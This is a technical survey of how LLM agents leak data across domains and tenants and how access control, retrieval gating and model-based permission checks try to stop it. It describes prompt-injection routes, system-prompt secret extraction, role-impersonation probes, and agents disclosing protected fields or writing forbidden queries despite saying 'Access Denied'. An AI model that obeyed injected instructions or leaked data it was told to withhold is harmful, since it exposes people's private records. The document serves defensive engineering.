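# Access control and governance layers for preventing data leakage by LLM agents

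## How LLM agents leak data and what access control is meant to stop

An LLM agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and carries out steps, such as searches and calls to other programs, to reach a user's goal. Organisations use agents to query databases, read shared documents, draft reports and send messages on behalf of their staff. This work requires access to the organisation's data, and few organisations let everyone see all of it. HR, finance and sales each hold records under their own access rules, and each such part of the data is called a domain. Customers or business units that share infrastructure but must not see each other's data are called tenants. Cross-domain leakage occurs when data from one domain or tenant reaches a person, agent or channel not authorised to receive it.

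In computer security, access control governs who may do what with which data. Its main ideas were developed between the 1970s and the 1990s, when requests came from people or from programs whose steps a programmer had fixed in advance. An LLM agent chooses its steps while it works, which causes much of the difficulty in controlling its access to data.

### The agent loop and one ordinary task

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, describes the common agent pattern as a loop. The model works out what the goal requires, picks a step, looks at the result and repeats until nothing is left to do. The step is usually a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function such as a database query or an email. The model only produces text that names the function and fills in its arguments. Ordinary program code reads that text, runs the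 function and adds the result to the model's next input.

All of that material sits in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The user's request, the operator's standing instructions, a page from the HR system and the body of an email from a stranger all arrive there as text. Anything in the window can turn up in whatever the model writes later, including the arguments of its next tool call. The window also has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that programmers of conventional distributed systems fix the sequence of calls in code and keep the control logic apart from untrusted data, whereas an agent works out its sequence at run time from text that mixes the two.

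Suppose Dana, who works in sales, asks an agent to prepare a proposal for a client. The agent can send email and search the company's shared files, which include HR and finance records. It looks up the client's past orders, opens the pricing rules, searches for colleagues who could staff the project, writes a draft, sends the draft to a second agent for checking, and emails the result to the client. Data can leak at nearly every step.

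### Four routes out

The agent can leak data through retrieval. Its search tool probably runs under a service account, a login for software rather than a person, and this one can read the whole shared drive. A search for suitable colleagues returns a spreadsheet of staff with their salaries. Dana could not open that file, but the agent can, and once its summary mentions pay, HR data has reached sales. Loose files make this easy because, as Lahjouji and Colaco note, file data usually carries no access rules of its own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. The natural remedy is to filter search results by the user's own permissions.

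A tool can also have too much authority. To write the proposal, the agent needs the client's payment terms from a finance database, and the connector to that database accepts any query. The agent mistakenly writes a query that returns every client's payment history. Even a perfect filter on file search would not prevent this, because the connector itself allows the query.

An agent can also send data it is allowed to read to the wrong recipient. Dana may see the discount floor, the lowest price the company will accept, but the client may not. The agent reads the floor with permission, then includes it in the email as a helpful remark about flexibility. Zhou and Zhang, who use a similar report-and-send task as an illustration, make the general point that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*,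 Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing control "putting strings on information". Their example was income data that a person gives to a tax adviser, who should not be able to pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They wrote that few computer systems had such controls at the time and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

The last route is leakage through internal channels, which the end user does not see. The checking agent receives the first agent's working notes, including salaries, along with the draft. A logging service stores the arguments of every tool call. The agent writes the discount floor to its memory, which persists between sessions, and recalls it next month for somebody in another department. A check on the final answer misses these leaks. Lahjouji and Colaco cite a benchmark of multi-agent systems in which internal channels raised total exposure well above exposure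 through outputs alone.

### Attackers and accidents

Any of these leaks can happen with or without an attacker. Lahjouji and Colaco treat what leaks and what triggers the leak as independent questions, which is useful because people tend to discuss agent security as if every leak had an attacker behind it.

The best-known trigger is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a message or document as an instruction although the text's author has no authority over the agent. For example, the client's requirements document might contain a line asking for the latest salary review as an attachment. Dana could also be dishonest and ask for salaries under the pretext of costing the project. Zhou and Zhang describe a leak caused by a tool, which starts forwarding data to an external service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same, so the agent sees no change.

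Agents can also leak data in ordinary use, without any of this. Lahjouji and Colaco report a benchmark in which agents needed private information to do a shared task, and state-of-the-art agents leaked a large fraction of it during legitimate collaboration. In another study they cite, individually harmless contributions together amounted to a violation. They also trace the leakage of database structure (table and column names, which can reveal what an organisation records about people) chiefly to the agent's own queries and error messages. Much of this literature consists of preprints, whose results Lahjouji and Colaco treat as provisional.

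The distinction affects which control to choose. A detector that looks for malicious text won't stop an agent from revealing the discount floor unprompted, but a rule that limits who can receive the floor works in both cases.

### The confused deputy

A very common failure in agents is called the confused deputy, a name that is older than agents themselves. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory. So that it could write that file, the staff gave it a licence to write to anything in the directory. Users could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed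 the name on, the operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did and used that right on the user's behalf. This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program with broad authority to do it for them. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who had started it, without being able to specify which one a given request relied on. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and at one point the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify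 an object and authorise the holder to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user did not have.

Dana's agent has the same problem as Hardy's compiler. Its service account corresponds to the compiler's licence, and a question from Dana or a line in the client's document corresponds to the file name. If anything, the agent is more exposed, because the compiler took a file name from the person running it, while an agent takes free text from everyone whose documents it reads.

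### Roles and attributes

To stop such misuse, an organisation first has to record who may do what. In role-based access control (RBAC), administrators attach permissions to roles and assign people to those roles. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992), which the US standards institute NIST lists as the original RBAC paper, argued that RBAC met the needs of non-military systems better than discretionary control, in which individual users, typically the owners of files, decide who else gets access. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) stressed that RBAC greatly simplifies administration. For example, an administrator can give a new sales hire one role instead of setting permissions file by file.

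Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave the idea its usual formal shape. There are sets of users $U$, roles $R$, permissions $P$ and sessions $S$. The relation $UA \subseteq U \times R$ records who holds which role, and $PA \subseteq P \times R$ records which permissions each role carries. A session $s$ belongs to one user, who switches on some or all of her roles, and the session has the permissions

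$$\bigcup_{r \in roles(s)} \{\, p \mid (p, r) \in PA \,\}$$

that is, everything that any active role carries. If Dana still holds a finance role from an earlier job, a session for the proposal can leave it switched off. Two extensions complete the picture. In a role hierarchy, senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones, as a physician inherits those of a health-care provider. Constraints rule out bad combinations: the same person should not be both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager, because that invites fraud. Users in this model are human beings, though Sandhu and colleagues remarked in passing that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots".

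Dana should see her own clients' files but not those of her colleagues' clients. With roles alone, the company would need something like a separate role for each account. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) instead computes the permission at the moment of the request. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a method that evaluates attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. In the guide's example, a rule lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the medical records of heart patients. When a new nurse practitioner joins the department, the rule and the records don't have to change. However, somebody must keep all the attributes correct across every system that relies on them.

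For Dana's company a small policy could look like this, with RBAC in the three role columns and ABAC in the last one.

| Action | Sales | HR | Finance | Condition on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a client's files | yes | no | yes | in sales, the requester handles that client |
| Read the discount floor | yes | no | yes | none |
| Read salary records | no | yes | no | the requester works on payroll |
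| Send email outside the company | yes | no | no | the address belongs to the client named in the task |

Applied to Dana instead of the service account, the policy keeps salaries out of the proposal and stops the agent from emailing a stranger. It does not stop the agent from emailing the discount floor to the client, because Dana may read the floor and may write to the client. Whether the email contains the floor depends on what happened earlier in the run, which a table of permissions does not record. Another mechanism would have to label the email with the origin of its contents. Sandhu and colleagues explicitly put the control of sequences of operations outside the scope of RBAC.

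Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* that a yes or no is too crude an answer to an access request. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of the same financial report. The manager gets figures and client names, while the analyst gets an overview with the sensitive figures left out and the names masked. A separate reasoning engine would decide what each person sees based on their identity, the setting and their apparent intent. The idea is attractive, but the paper does not test it.

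### Deciding and enforcing

Some part of the system has to enforce a policy for it to have any effect. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a guarded door, and set out principles for the guard's work that engineers still use. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system should check every access to every object and reuse earlier results only with caution, because permissions may have changed. They also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which users soon complain about, while a mistake in a rule that denies access tends to let people in, which may go unnoticed.

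Modern access control systems separate decisions from enforcement. A policy decision point evaluates each request against the rules and attributes, and a policy enforcement point in the request's path allows or blocks it. NIST lists the two as separate components in an example ABAC system that it built with industry partners. Cyberhaven, a security vendor, explains that this separation lets an organisation change its rules centrally without modifying each application. A governance control plane extends the same idea to agents. For an agent, the obvious enforcement point is the code between the model's proposed tool call and the function itself.

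A system can make a correct access decision and still fail to enforce it, even when each component does its job. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The policy records both limits, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail without either limit. The mail service accepts the credential because it is valid, and will deliver anything to anyone.

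### Why agents strain these models

Zhou and Zhang name three difficulties that agents add. They argue from worked examples rather than measurements, so they don't establish how often each one causes a leak in practice.

When Dana submits the request, nobody knows which files the proposal will need, so the initial grant has to leave room for discovery while still limiting what the agent does next. This complicates least privilege. For example, one plan might process approved records locally, while another collects a wider dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task doesn't require that plan. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for a plan $\pi$ that meets the goal well enough and whose required permissions fit inside the current grant, $A(\pi) \subseteq G$, and to ask for a specific extension only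 if it finds none.

Information can influence a decision without granting authority. If the company directory gives a client contact's address, the agent should use it, because it already has permission to share the information with that contact. If a retrieved document tells the agent to copy in a second person, doing so would be a new disclosure, which needs approval from somebody entitled to give it. Both the address and the instruction are relevant text in the same context window. Restricting the format of the text does not help much. Suppose a workflow lets a source answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is ready for external release. A "yes" is enough to send confidential data out of the company, so the system has to check whether that source had the right to approve the release.

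The effects of a tool call can also arrive late or overlap. If Dana cancels the proposal, the checking agent may keep running. Cached search results can remain available after she loses access to the files they came from. An email that timed out may already have been sent, so a retry could send it twice. Checking the original tool call doesn't resolve these problems, so Zhou and Zhang want access control to track active agents, derived data and pending operations for as long as the task runs. Even with this tracking, revoking a permission can block future reads but cannot recall data a recipient already has.

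## Asking the model itself to follow the permission rules

The easiest way to apply the policy at Dana's company is to write it into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator puts before every request. The prompt states that Dana works in sales and that sales staff may not see salaries, and the model must withhold whatever the rules forbid. Nobody has to label files or change database permissions. Researchers have also trained models on roles, altered a model's internal state to suit the user's department, and used a second model to check the first. In each case, a language model makes the access decision through the same text prediction that produces the rest of its output.

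### Rules in the system prompt

Models often break such rules under pressure. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested 363 models from OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt with an order never to disclose it, and an AI agent steered by a researcher tried to talk the model into revealing it. The attempt worked at least once on 296 models. Of the other 67, the researchers discarded 17 and had not finished testing 50, so none has been shown to be secure. The count includes any model that gave in even once to a persistent attacker, so it doesn't measure the chance of a leak in ordinary use. The secret was also a random code, which carries less meaning than confidential data such as a salary.

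*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested what agents running on DeepSeek and Claude models put into tool calls under increasingly strict policies. In 60 of 120 sessions, the agent copied protected fields into a tool call, on average 3.25 of the four fields in a profile. Leaks fell steadily with stricter policies for the DeepSeek models but not for the Claude models. With only six sessions per policy cell, that difference could be noise.

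Company policies usually combine several conditions, which makes them harder for a model to follow. *OrgAccess* (Sanyal et al., 2025) tests models on synthetic organisational hierarchies with 40 types of permission, where a model must grant each request fully, grant it partly or reject it. On the hard cases, which involve five permissions at once, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 score of only 0.27. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's decisions of a given kind that are right) and recall (the share of cases calling for that decision that the model finds), so a perfect score is 1.

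### Permissions that a program can verify

It can be hard to prove that a written answer breaks a rule, but databases make it easy. A text-to-SQL system turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the query names the tables and columns it reads. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, took two standard collections of such questions, Spider and BIRD, and gave each of their 233 databases four roles. One role sees everything, another sees some of the tables, a third sees all tables but only some columns, and the last sees very little. If user $u$ may read tables $T_u$ and, within table $t$, columns $C_u(t)$, then a query $y$ complies when

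$$tab(y) \subseteq T_u \quad\text{and}\quad col(y,t) \subseteq C_u(t) \ \text{ for every } t \in tab(y).$$

A program applied this test to about 55,000 questions and labelled each one "permit" or "deny".

In the one-step set-up, the model received the role's permissions and the question, and either wrote a query or refused. In the two-step set-up, it wrote the query without seeing the permissions, and GPT-4o-mini then checked the query. The researchers also fine-tuned two of the models, continuing their training on example questions with roles attached, all from Spider. The table gives F1 scores for refusals when the prompts contained no worked examples.

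| Model | One step, Spider / BIRD | Two steps, Spider / BIRD | Fine-tuned, Spider / BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.85 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.85 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.66 |

A separate check helped every model, but the gain depended on which model did the checking. When Llama or Mistral did it, F1 on Spider fell below 0.70. Fine-tuned Mistral had the best score on Spider but lost most of its advantage on BIRD, where the databases are more complex and the policies longer. Some replies from the smaller models began with "Access Denied" and then gave the forbidden query.

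Performance was also worse with longer policies. When policy length increased from about 2,700 to about 22,700 characters, the F1 of the two-step version fell from 0.90 to 0.69, and the reported rate of forbidden queries let through rose from 5.5% to 33%. The 33% figure conflicts with the paper's reported recall of 0.97 on refusals for the long policies, which would mean that hardly any forbidden query got through. At least one of these measures must therefore differ from the paper's description of it, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the exact leakage rate.

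The policies in BIRD consist of SQL GRANT statements, the commands administrators use to set who may read what in a database. A database that had loaded those statements would reject the forbidden queries itself, however long the policy, so a model adds nothing as a guard for rules about tables and columns. The model can still help by writing queries that stay within the user's permissions or by explaining refusals.

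The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and few studies have directly tested whether 2026 models follow role permissions. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) warns that a model that scores well on ordinary text-to-SQL tests might still violate permissions often, or reject questions that it could answer from permitted data.

### Training roles into the model

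In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented two companies, each with a hierarchy of 20 roles. They fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma families, each with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, to answer permitted requests and refuse the rest. Each test set had 1,000 requests, half of which the model was supposed to refuse. Some of these came from roles that did not exist or had garbled names.

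On the data adapted from an existing collection of instructions, the models wrongly granted 24–34% of the forbidden requests and wrongly refused 17–23% of the permitted ones. When the researchers trained the same models to answer only yes or no, these rates fell to 20–31% and 5–12%. ModernBERT, a text classifier that cannot write answers, wrongly granted about 18%. The researchers had assigned instructions to roles by grouping similar texts, so some boundaries between roles may have been arbitrary, and a real company's rules could be easier to learn. Even so, an organisation would not accept an HR system that granted a fifth of forbidden requests.

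Training also makes the policy part of the model. If Dana moves to finance, the operator can change the role in the prompt, but if the company changes what finance may see, someone has to retrain the model. In *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), the model checks permissions as part of its reasoning by comparing the permission labels on the information with the user's.

### Steering the model's internal state

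A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces different activations depending on which department's permissions apply, and that in the middle layers these form separate clusters. They average the activations for each department over a small set of sample questions to get an "anchor" $c_p$. When a user from department $p$ asks something, the system measures how far the activations $h$ lie from that anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the system adds a steering vector

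$$v = \alpha\,(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_{j} (c_j - h)$$

in each chosen layer, where $j$ runs over the departments the user has no access to and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strengths. The vector pulls the activations towards the user's own department and pushes them away from the others. This needs no retraining, though it does need access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't offer.

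The test used 11,000 questions across HR, finance, legal, sales and R&D, on Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B-it. Attackers who pretended to hold another role succeeded in 28–31% of attempts when the department's rules were in the prompt, and in 8–10% with steering. The paper's headline reduction of 90.7% is relative to a weaker baseline, a prompt without any permission rules. In ordinary use, the violation rate fell from 1.8–3.3% with rules in the prompt to 0.5–0.9% with steering, but this rate counts restricted terms in the output, so it could miss a paraphrased secret. Responses took 10–25% longer with steering than with the prompt without rules. On Gemma, steering also handled permitted requests less well than putting the rules in the prompt.

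### A second model as judge

Li and colleagues, who propose Agent Access Control, argue that the main model should not guard itself, because an attacker can manipulate it through the text it reads and because guarding distracts it from the task. They propose a separate reasoning engine in which a neural part would interpret the situation and a symbolic part, such as formal logic, would enforce principles like least privilege. An engine outside the main model is easier to audit, but one built into it would respond faster and have more of the context.

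*LLMAC* (Zisad and Hasan, 2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to judge requests to a system for submitting, reviewing and grading homework. The model reached 98.5% accuracy, against 14.5% for RBAC and 58.5% for ABAC. The comparison is unconvincing. Random guessing would get about half of all yes-or-no decisions right, so the RBAC version can't have been a fair attempt at the task. The correct answers came from evaluating seven written policies on each request, so a program that did the same would get everything right.

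An LLM judge also reads text that an attacker can influence, such as the query or draft it is checking. Serpa and colleagues advise against letting a judge make consequential decisions alone, but one could still serve as an extra layer behind fixed checks.

### The case for involving the model

Most of these tests reduce access to a yes or no, and ordinary software handles that well. The better argument for relying on the model is that it can vary how much detail an answer gives. One paragraph in a company report can contain public growth figures and a confidential acquisition plan. A filter that can only keep or remove the whole paragraph must either leak the plan or withhold the public figures. In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) propose graduated disclosure, in which the model reads everything and adjusts the detail of its answer to the user's access level. An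 intern might learn that the company was profitable, while an executive gets the exact revenue. Srivastav and colleagues argue that the model has to see the revenue even to tell the intern that the company was profitable.

They wrote 100 fictional company records in eight layers, from a public title up to board decisions, and merged each record's layers into a single text. Interns may see the first layer, analysts the first three, managers the first six and executives all eight. They then trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers whose level of detail suited the user's role and penalising each forbidden fact, even a rounded or reworded one. The leakage rate below is the share of answers that reveal at least one fact above the user's level.

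| Method | Leakage rate | Answers both correct and free of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B, rules in the prompt | 46.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B behind a trained yes/no gate | 61.0% | 37.1% |
| Mistral Large 3, rules in the prompt | 28.7% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.1, rules in the prompt | 17.9% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, with GPT-5.1 filtering its answers | 10.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, trained with the disclosure reward | 6.3% | 90.3% |

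The gate did worst because, once it allowed an answer, nothing limited the detail. Using bigger models helped, as did adding a second model as a filter, but training the small model on the actual goal helped most. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the training reward and scored the test, which could have favored the trained model, but the gap remained when Mistral Small 4 rescored the answers. The overall rates understate the risk for restricted users because a quarter of the questions came from executives, who are allowed to see everything. For the other roles, the rates are about a third higher, roughly 8% for the trained model and 24% for GPT-5.1.

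The study leaves the main question open because it does not compare the trained model with a filter that removes layers above the user's role before the merge. Since the records began as separate layers, such a filter would have leaked none of the higher ones. The study describes splitting millions of real documents this way as impractical. That may be true, but the benchmark cannot show it because its records come already split. The roles are also strictly nested, so each one sees everything the role below sees. HR and finance do not fit this pattern because each holds data the other may not see, and cross-domain leakage mostly concerns such cases.

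When a supposed intern claimed to have been promoted or to have a manager's authority, the trained Qwen model leaked information on at most 8 of 100 questions, versus up to 73 when the rules were in the prompt. It also withstood direct injection attempts, but Llama and Gemma models with the same training did not. Srivastav and colleagues say their method should not be used alone and recommend input filters before it and output scanners after it.

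### Fixed checks first

A leakage rate of 6% may be acceptable for hints about a product roadmap, but not for medical records. Nobody can predict which answers will leak, and an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one does. A database permission gives the same result every time, regardless of how the request is worded.

*Permit* (2026) objects that filters outside the model leak too, because retrieval goes wrong, software misclassifies documents, and models infer hidden facts from permitted ones. The risk of inference is a reason to have the model withhold information as well. The other errors are more tolerable, since an administrator who finds a wrong label can correct it and rely on the correction.

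The evidence suggests that fixed checks should decide what enters the model's context, and that the model may then shape its answers within those limits. If ordinary software applies Dana's permissions before the agent reads anything, no instruction hidden in a client's document can extract salaries, because the model never received them. However, a model that isn't given the revenue can't tell an intern that the company was profitable unless somebody has stored that statement at the intern's level. An organisation that wants the model to write such summaries has to give it the figure and accept that the figure will sometimes leak.

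A filter based on Dana's permissions still lets the discount floor through, as it should. Telling the model not to reveal the floor to the client will probably work most of the time, but to make sure, the company needs a check on the outgoing email that does not depend on the model.

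## Filtering what an agent can retrieve

Dana's agent finds much of what it reads for the proposal by searching the company's shared files. For ordinary software to apply her permissions before the agent reads anything, the search needs a permission check.

### Relevance and permission

Agents usually search documents by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input. The software first splits every document into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get vectors that lie close together. When the agent searches for colleagues who could staff the project, the software converts that query into a vector too, picks the $k$ passages with the nearest vectors, and adds their text to the prompt. *Authorization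 Before Retrieval* (2026), a blog post, argues that authorisation belongs at this step because the application, not the user, chooses the material.

Nothing in the procedure depends on who is asking. The staff spreadsheet with salaries matches Dana's search very well, and it would match just as well if a visitor had typed the query. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorisation gap. Keyword search has it too, since it also ranks documents by how well they fit the query. Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, define secure retrieval as returning only the set

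$$\{\, d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \ \wedge\ P(u,d) = \text{permit} \,\}$$

where $q$ is the query, $u$ the user, $D$ the whole collection of documents, $\theta$ the lowest relevance score that counts as a match, and $P$ the access policy, which can use roles, attributes or both. A document has to pass both tests, so a high relevance score can't make up for a missing permission. The condition also needs the right $u$. With the agent's service account in Dana's place, the second test removes nothing.

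### From ingestion to prompt

Arceo and Narsing built this condition into OGX (formerly Llama Stack), an open-source server for running agents. When OGX ingests a document, it tags the document with attributes of the tenant that owns it, and every passage cut from the document inherits the tags.

When a search request arrives, the server reads the user's identity and attributes, such as roles, teams and projects, from the login token. It then checks whether the user may use the requested vector store (the collection of passages to search). By default, it allows the request only if the user owns the store or has attributes that match the store's. If a finance user requests the engineering store, the server refuses before running the search or calling the model.

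Several groups can share one store, so the server also filters individual passages by their tags. The remaining passages go into the prompt, and the model answers from them. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may reveal anything it receives, so all the checks happen before any passage reaches the model. This also lets tenants share models safely. Giving each of $N$ tenants its own copy of $M$ models would take $N \times M$ deployments, while sharing takes $M$.

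### A test with three tenants

To test the design, Arceo and Narsing invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents of roughly a page and some overlap in topics. They ran the agent loop either in the client (the program on the user's side) or on the server, and tested each version with permission checks on the search ("gated") and without them ("ungated"). Each of the four set-ups received 300 queries that the user was entitled to make, 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents, and 90 prompt-injection probes. The injection probes used instruction overrides, claims to another role, fake debugging requests or context manipulation.

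| Agent loop | Search | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Ungated | 98–100% | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Client | Gated | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server | Ungated | 98–100% | 56 of 90 (62%) |
| Server | Gated | 0% | 0 of 90 |

The third column gives the cross-tenant leakage rate, the share of cross-tenant probes in which the search returned at least one unauthorised passage. A probe counts even if the model did not repeat the passage in an answer. Arceo and Narsing also report an authorisation violation rate, the share of all calls to the system that returned unauthorised data. Because those calls include permitted queries, this rate depends on the mix of queries in the test. Gating reduced both rates to zero.

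The probes almost guaranteed high ungated rates. A finance user asked for engineering documents, the store held a hundred of them, and the search found some. The rates therefore don't show how often a finance employee would come across engineering files in ordinary work. In a separate test, Arceo and Narsing used artificial vectors that made different tenants' documents look nearly alike, and ungated search leaked in 52% of queries.

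The injection probes leaked less often than the plain ones. This fits Arceo and Narsing's explanation that the ungated search leaked through normal relevance ranking rather than because of the attack. The attacker's wording made no difference to the gated search because the policy does not depend on the query.

The zeros follow from the design if the code works, so the test mainly checks for bugs. With no leaks in 300 probes, the true leak rate could still be about 1%. Arceo and Narsing also tested their own system, with a simple stand-in for the login service. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 118 studies of RAG defences and had reservations about the independence of the evaluation in 109 of them, because researchers almost always test their own defences.

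The checks added about 19 ms to each search: roughly 14 ms to call the authentication server, 5 ms to look up the tenant's store and less than 1 ms to evaluate the policy. The model took 3 to 7 seconds to reply through a commercial service and about 450 ms on a rented or company-owned graphics processor.

### Who runs the check

In the table, client-side gating does as well as server-side gating. The client scored zero because it called the gated search every time. A compromised client could call an ungated search or tamper with the agent's tool calls, and would then leak as much as a system with no gate. None of the probes came from a compromised client, so the case for server-side gating rests on this argument rather than on the measurements.

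An honest client can fail the same way if a programmer forgets the filter. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated such bugs in a system that filtered results in application code, and 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked another tenant's data. No queries leaked data when the database did the filtering. They added bugs only to the first design, so the 0.2% reflects the bugs they chose. Still, a filter in the database applies to every query, whether or not the programmer knows about it.

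If the server applies the access check to every search, a client can't skip it, wherever the agent loop runs. Arceo and Narsing still want the whole loop on the server, so that the server can also authorise other tools and keep each tenant's conversations apart. This added about 3 seconds per request in their test, and at high load the client-side version handled about twice as many requests. They consider a client-side loop reasonable where the organisation trusts all its tenants.

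### Filtering before or after the search

The secure-retrieval condition doesn't specify which of its two tests comes first, but the order affects how much the user finds. A system can filter first, removing every forbidden passage and comparing the query with all the others. This gives exact results but is slow when millions of passages remain, so vector databases use approximate indexes. A common one, HNSW, links each vector to similar vectors, and a search follows the links while keeping a list of the best candidates so far. A system can instead filter afterwards, removing from the finished list any passages the user isn't allowed to see.

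If a user may see a share $s$ of all passages and the search keeps $m$ candidates, about $s \times m$ remain after filtering. Alibaba Cloud's documentation gives an example in which a filter matches 10% of rows and the search keeps 40 candidates, leaving four on average. For a user who may see only 1%, the same 40 candidates would leave fewer than one on average, and many searches would return nothing even though suitable documents exist.

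Arceo and Narsing measured this effect with a database that can only filter after searching, and they fetched five times as many candidates as they needed. Recall@5 is the share of the user's true top five passages that the search returns.

| Passages in the store | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

No forbidden passage got through at any store size, but at 50,000 passages the search returned only one in 500 of the passages it should have found. The agent can't see that results are missing, so it may tell Dana that the company has no relevant documents. Recall fell in exact proportion to the size of the store, which suggests that the user's own passages made up a smaller share of it as it grew. A tenant that always owned a third of the passages should lose far fewer results, since about eight of the 25 candidates would pass the filter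 and only five are needed.

An obvious remedy is to fetch more candidates. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how many more with an inflation factor

$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{|D(idx)|}{|D(idx) \cap D(r)|} \right\rceil$$

which is the number of passages in index $idx$ divided by the number that role $r$ may read there, rounded up. A role that may read 1% needs a list 100 times as long. If the list would outgrow the index, the search becomes a full scan.

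Other methods adapt the search itself. pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, can keep scanning until it has enough permitted results, as pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* describes. Inline filtering checks each passage's permissions during the search, though *VADER* (2026) warns that such a search can stop before it reaches closer permitted passages. *An In-Depth Study of Filter-Agnostic Vector Search on a PostgreSQL Database System* (2026) recommends filtering first when a user may see very few passages, since an exact comparison with a few hundred passages is quick.

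A permission filter inside the database keeps forbidden passages from leaving it, but a search that uses an approximate index may still miss relevant passages the user is allowed to see. With these indexes, pgvector applies the filter after it scans the index, and *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) advises practitioners to plan for lower recall as filters get more selective. Arceo and Narsing recommend that production systems use databases that accept the permission filter as part of the search, such as pgvector, Qdrant or Milvus, but their claim that recall then stays perfect at any size is too strong for approximate indexes. Budigi and Sirigiri's database-level filter, which ran on pgvector, leaked nothing and was fast, but they did not measure recall, and their version of pgvector predates iterative scans.

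Another drawback of filtering in the application is that forbidden passages have already left the database. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Namboothiri in which systems that retrieve first and filter afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of basic queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leakage with the same order of steps, so one study probably measured leakage before the filter and the other after it. The difference matters if the retrieved passages are logged or passed to another agent or a re-ranking model before the filter runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after retrieval as insufficient on its own, because a single faulty filter would expose forbidden passages to the model.

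Permission checks can also improve retrieval. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) tested the memory of an agent that talks with several people, using 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. Its policy admits a stored item only if everyone present may see it. Without the check, 82% of contexts contained a forbidden item, which took up space that should have gone to permitted ones. On one type of question, recall@5 without the check fell from 0.974 to 0.616 as the number of similar facts about other people rose from zero to eight. With the check applied before ranking, it stayed at 0.974. Filtering the top 20 candidates after ranking worked equally well overall, because eight distractors were too few to fill the list.

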